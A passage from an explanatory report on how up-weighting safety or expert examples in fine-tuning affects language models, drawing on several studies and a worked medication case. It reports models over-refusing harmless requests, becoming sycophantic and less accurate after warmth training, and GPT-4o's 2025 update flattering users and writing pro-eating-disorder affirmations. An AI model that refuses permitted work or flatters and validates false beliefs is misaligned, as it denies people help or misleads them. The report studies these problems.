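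| Over-refusal | The model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one | He asks for help writing to his doctor about stopping, and the model declines | Make harmless requests in similar words |
| Loss of ability | The model can no longer do something it could do before | It no longer warns him that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels | Repeat ordinary exams |
| Shift of manner | A new tone changes what the model presents as true | It becomes gentler with everyone, and agrees when he says that feeling flat proves the drug is damaging his brain | Ask a factual question neutrally, then again with a sad remark and a mistaken belief |

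Over-refusal often starts with a surface cue, but over-refusal and reliance on surface cues need separate tests. A cue can also make a model too permissive, as with the word "lithium" in the table, and a model can refuse too readily even when it understands the request correctly.

Over-refusal is easy to mistake for lost ability, because a refusal scores no marks on a test. If a model's mathematics score collapses, evaluators should read its answers to check whether it got the questions wrong or refused them.

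### How refusals spread

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and included a few hundred safety demonstrations, which made up 3% of the examples. The model became much safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. But with too much safety training, models refused safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured how far this can go when hard cases dominate training. For *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, they collected prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. They had two Llama 3 models answer each of 5,000 such prompts 64 times, and three other models judge the answers. They defined a prompt's difficulty as the share of its answers that at least two judges rated harmful.

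For each model, the researchers kept about 2,400 prompts on which it sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. They fine-tuned the model on the hardest half, training it to copy one of its own safe answers to each prompt. The table shows results on new disguised requests and on harmless prompts written in the same style.

| Training | 8B model: harmful answers | 8B model: harmless look-alikes refused | 3B model: harmful answers | 3B model: harmless look-alikes refused |
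|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |

Refusal rates on two collections of look-alikes rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. The problem also affected plain requests with no disguise. After training on the hardest half, the larger model refused 32.0% of these, up from 4.5%, and the smaller one refused 55.1%, up from 5.1%.

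Training on the same number of ordinary prompts had a far smaller effect on refusals, so the content of the hard prompts must account for most of the increase. But ordinary prompts alone cut the smaller model's harmful answers from 20.1% to 11.8%. Part of its improvement may therefore come from fine-tuning of any kind.

These models were trained only on hard prompts, whereas the 500 cases in the earlier mixture would make up about a third of training at weight 50. The experiment used an extreme share of hard prompts, so it can't show the share at which the damage begins.

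### Refusal triggers

Refusals spread to harmless requests because a harmful request is mostly made of harmless parts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help creating a testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the entire message with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate refusal with "create a video" or even "can you help me". Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues *refusal triggers*.

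To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep as much of the rest as possible. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 from which others had removed the safety training, using the loss

$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x, \text{answer})$$

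Here α is the weight on the refusals, which isn't the same as their training share.

| Test request | Refused before training | Refused after training, α = 1 | Refused after training, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| The same request, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| A much looser version | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Lowering the weight is the simplest remedy, and it helped most with the requests least like the training data. But at α = 0.2 the model still refused most of the requests that closely matched the training data, so a lower weight alone didn't teach it which part of the request mattered.

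The medication case also has potential triggers. The man mentions a mood stabiliser, short appointments and nightly conversations, but none of these is why endorsing his plan is wrong. If all three appear often in the case set and rarely elsewhere, weighting the set heavily could make the model cautious with anyone who complains about short appointments.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, give another kind of evidence that models can recognise harmful material by simple cues. They used small classifiers to find the parts of two models that best separated true answers from false ones in reasoning tasks, then disabled the top tenth of these parts in the early layers. Classifiers trained on the altered models did little better than chance at telling true answers from false ones, but they still separated safe from unsafe material almost perfectly.

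Hu and colleagues conclude that refusals don't rely on deep reasoning. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their classifier results, which may only mean that harmful material is easier to recognise than a false conclusion. Their training results give it more practical support. On average, jailbreaks succeeded 26.0% of the time against a Llama 2 model trained with ordinary safety examples, and 7.6% when the examples included step-by-step reasons. Reasoning examples without safety content lowered the rate from 39.7% to 28.5%, so some of the benefit came from learning to reason before answering.

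### Harmless look-alikes as a remedy

Gupta and colleagues also tried following each hard prompt with a harmless one in the same disguised style, which they paired with a helpful answer from the model itself. This kept all the hard prompts unchanged but halved their share of the examples.

| Training with look-alikes added | 8B model: harmful answers | 8B model: harmless look-alikes refused | 3B model: harmful answers | 3B model: harmless look-alikes refused |
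|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Look-alikes undid much of the over-refusal, though both models still refused more often than before any training. Some protection was also lost. On another set of harmful prompts, the larger model trained on the random half gave harmful answers 4.4% of the time, slightly more than its 3.2% before training.

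The mixed versions give up some safety to gain some helpfulness, although Gupta and colleagues describe them as strictly better trade-offs. Suppose the larger model receives 1,000 prompts in this style, 100 of them harmful. With look-alikes added to the hardest half, it would give about three more harmful answers and make about 313 fewer wrongful refusals. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm those three answers could do.

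When the training mix included look-alikes, a model trained on the hardest half of the prompts gave fewer harmful answers than one trained on a random half, but refused more harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push the model towards refusing anything in that style, while a broader range teaches it a finer distinction. If so, a team that gives the most weight to its hardest cases should expect more over-refusal than one that spreads the same weight across easy and hard cases.

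The experiment has no version that mixes in ordinary harmless prompts instead of look-alikes, so it doesn't separate the effect of the look-alikes' content from the effect of a smaller share of hard prompts. Xue and colleagues come closer to that comparison by training on the same refusals with either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones.

| Llama 3 without its original safety training | Before | With about 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
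|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Difficult look-alikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, on one benchmark | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The 248 matched examples did far more to prevent over-refusal than a general set almost 90 times as large, but they also led to more harmful answers. When the researchers made the harmless examples less similar to the harmful requests, general refusals rose from 21% to as much as 60%, while harmful answers fell from 8.0% to about 4%.

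This is good evidence for pairing each hard case with a harmless one that shares its details. The man could mention the same tablets, short appointments and nightly conversations, then ask for help writing a message to his doctor about stopping. The best response would simply help him write it. In this pair, the words "doctor" and "stopping" no longer predict that the model should decline.

A case set would need a different way of counting refusals, however. Xue and colleagues searched for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The psychiatrist's preferred reply begins "I can't confirm that", so such a search could easily count it as a refusal, even though the reply goes on to offer help.

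### When more weight costs task performance

Look-alikes can limit over-refusal, but a team may also want to preserve a model's good conduct while training it for something else. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (*Selective Generalization*, 2025) tested whether a small set of good examples can do this. They compared seven methods for training a model on a narrow task without causing bad behaviour more widely.

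In their medical experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally produces emergent misalignment on other subjects. They wanted the model to give bad medical advice but behave well everywhere else. The bad advice stood in for any narrow behaviour that a developer wants to teach without side effects. To protect the rest of the model's behaviour, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses.

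Mixing in these examples taught the model to do well on them, but it still misbehaved on other questions. Multiplying their loss by a large enough weight prevented the wider misalignment, but the model then learned the medical task less well.

The same conflict appeared in an experiment closer to ordinary training. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user asked the assistant to confirm a proposed answer, which was always right, so the assistant always agreed. The model got better at finding divisors and at related arithmetic, but it also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted only questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the change.

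No training example showed sycophancy, but the model apparently learned to agree because agreement was always correct in the data. Similarly, a case set where the expert always declines the user's request could teach a model to decline, which is another reason to include cases where the user is right.

### A penalty for drift

The best of the seven methods in both experiments was a *KL penalty*, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a frozen copy from before training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. At one position in a response, a common form is

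$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

The sum covers every token v that could come next, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen copy. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. Training then lowers

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\overline{D}_{\text{KL}}$$

where the bar means an average over the positions in the protective examples, and β sets how much drift costs.

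Suppose a protective example contains the words "you should call your doctor", and only three words could plausibly follow "you should". The table compares the original model with one that has memorised the example and one that has drifted towards bad advice.

| | Original | Memorised | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "call" | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "ask" | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
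| Probability of "stop" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Supervised loss on "call" | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.61 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.42 | 1.03 |

Both measures penalise the drifted model, but supervised training rewards memorising the exact word, which the KL penalty discourages as another change in the model's behaviour. The KL penalty also uses the probabilities of all three words, so each example carries more information about how the model used to behave. These differences probably explain why a penalty on a few hundred examples protected the model better than giving those examples extra weight, although Azarbal and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

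The medical result is more reliable than the sycophancy results, which varied widely between runs. It varied little, and other researchers independently found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing on the same data. Neither experiment removed the trade-off entirely, even with the penalty.

A KL penalty can only preserve what the model already does. Before its training on bad advice, Qwen3-8B gave no misaligned answers in the researchers' evaluation, so there was good behaviour to preserve. If the original model would have endorsed the man's plan, a penalty on the medication case would preserve that failure. A team would do better to use ordinary supervised training on its cases and apply the penalty to everyday requests the model already handles well. When Anthropic's automated researchers searched for sycophancy remedies, training to match a frozen copy closed more of the gap than changing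 the examples alone, which gives this approach some support.

### How close the protective examples must be

A small set of good examples may protect the assistant's behaviour only on similar subjects. In the experiment with divisors, Azarbal and colleagues tried to prevent sycophancy with examples in which the assistant corrected users about capital cities, but only corrections of wrong divisors protected its answers about divisors.

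The researchers also studied the effect with an artificial task. They taught Gemma 2 2B to give a point on a plane one of three colours, depending on its position and an accompanying word from one of seven categories. Once the model had learned this rule perfectly, they switched two of the colours with each other in cases where the word was about positive emotions, and trained the model only on those cases. It learned the new rule but applied it to the other categories too, and its accuracy in every one of them fell to zero.

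Adding examples with a single word from another category preserved the old rule for that word but helped little elsewhere. Adding five words from one category also preserved the rule for some categories that were missing from the new data. Varied examples therefore preserved the rule more broadly than one repeated example did. The rule was about coloured points, however, so the result may not carry over to advice about medication.

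These results seem to conflict with those of Kutasov and colleagues, whose advice set improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the ones it contained. But that set had long responses with reasons, and the model trained on it was far more capable than Gemma 2 2B. A team with short responses or a small model should probably assume that each case helps only in closely similar situations, and should vary the setting, user and subject of its cases before raising their weight.

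### Warmth that changes the answer

Training on tone alone can change how accurate a model is. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. Their data came from 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 message pairs, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They rewrote each response to be warmer while aiming to keep its content, then trained each model on the rewritten set for two epochs.

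The models trained for warmth made more mistakes on all four tests, which covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The 7.4-point average is for unmodified questions and is lower than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

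The gap between the warm and original models also grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added an expression of sadness to the user's message. It was 11 points when they added a mistaken belief, and 12.1 when they added both a mistaken belief and an emotion. Anger and happiness didn't change the gap significantly. The man with the tablets has a mistaken belief and might well express sadness, so he is the kind of user a warmer model is more likely to mislead.

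Four checks make other explanations less likely:

- **General ability and safety:** The warm models scored about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Length:** Warm responses were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877. After adjusting for this, warmth still added 7.0 points to the error rate.
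- **Fine-tuning in general:** The researchers rewrote the same responses in a cold style and trained three of the models on them. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.
- **Instructions instead of training:** Telling three of the models to be warm, without any fine-tuning, produced similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

The cold versions are the most convincing control, because they used the same conversations. But the warm responses contained validating language as well as friendly words, and a phrase like "that makes complete sense" is also a judgement about whether someone is right. The experiment therefore shows that this way of training warmth reduces accuracy. A warm style that never validates mistaken beliefs might reduce it less.

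Up-weighting a case set could also change the model's tone. If the experts' good responses are consistently warmer than the rest of the training data, the model could become more agreeable everywhere. If the failing responses are warmer, as in the medication case, where the endorsing reply is more flattering than the good one, preference training could make the model cold. Writing some failures coldly and some good responses warmly would stop tone from predicting the expert's verdict.

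Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test a way to restore accuracy while keeping the model warm. The nearest tested remedy is the KL penalty from the experiment with divisors, where training had also unintentionally made a model more agreeable. Checks on general ability would not have revealed the loss of accuracy, so a team has to test the model on factual questions in which users express emotions and mistaken beliefs.

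### A production example

A similar shift reached a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The update involved reward signals based on user feedback, not an expert case set, so it is evidence about weighting in general. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 25 April and later wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and that ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

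A small change in weight can reverse which response earns the higher reward. Suppose the main signal scores the good reply to the man 0.4 higher than the endorsement, while a signal based on users' ratings scores the endorsement 0.9 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the user signal 0.3, the good reply leads by 0.13. If the user signal's weight rises to 0.5, the endorsement leads by 0.05 and training starts to favour it.

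OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence. A case set could have the same problem if its experts reliably spot failures but approve responses too easily. Giving both kinds of label the same extra weight would then strengthen the less reliable approvals as much as the failure labels.

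### Small seeds and two-sided tests

Developers may be able to avoid heavy weighting in supervised fine-tuning by adding a small set of targeted examples for each principle before strengthening it with reinforcement learning. Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, used this approach to train a 501-billion-parameter production model, as described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Safety examples made up 1.62% of the examples in the alignment model's supervised fine-tuning but 0.18% of the tokens.

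The reason for this seeding is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Reflection approximates the growth of a behaviour as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, g is its advantage in reward over the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training method. If the behaviour appears in 0.1% of responses, π(1−π) is about 0.001. If a seed set raises the share to 5%, π(1−π) rises to 0.0475, so growth starts about 48 times as fast. A related formula predicted reward gains across 318 training runs reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.79.

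A small set can therefore have a large effect if later training rewards the same behaviour. The equation also applies to unwanted habits. If the grader gives slightly higher scores to responses that mention a doctor, a habit of mentioning doctors everywhere will grow.

Reflection used this approach to teach the model to admit when it doesn't know a fact. The seed set was about two thirds admissions of ignorance and one third correct answers, so it showed the model when to answer as well as when to admit ignorance. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 1, an admission 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. The model made fewer confident errors, while its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed about the same.

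The safety training was harder to balance. Although the seed set included harmless requests that looked harmful, reinforcement learning used only one harmless task for every five harmful ones. This stage raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection then merged this model's behaviour with that of another model trained mainly for technical work, which reversed most of the drop in answers to harmless requests. After both stages, refusals of harmful requests were about 3.5% higher than after supervised fine-tuning, and answers to harmless requests were about 1.6% lower. Reflection doesn't report a version without the seed set or with a different ratio, so the separate effect of each choice is unknown.

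The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection measured this on human-written conversations, 100 for each of 15 kinds of harm. About half of them included attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A breakdown by type of request is more informative than the two averages.

| Type of request | Desired response | Share of desired responses |
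|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but permissible | Answer | 70.8% |
| Harmful, with unclear intent or an innocent framing | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

The model did worst on sensitive but permissible requests, and many cases in an expert set would be of this kind. A language model scored the responses, and its scores matched the majority of three human raters on 91.5% of a sample of 600. This is evidence that the scores measure whether the tested model answered, refused or redirected.

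The test doesn't measure how well a model handles a request. If a rater classed the man's request as harmful, both replies would pass, the psychiatrist's because it redirects him and the evasive one because it declines. If a rater classed the request as permissible, both would fail because neither gives him what he asked for. To separate the two replies, the test would also need the psychiatrist's criteria.
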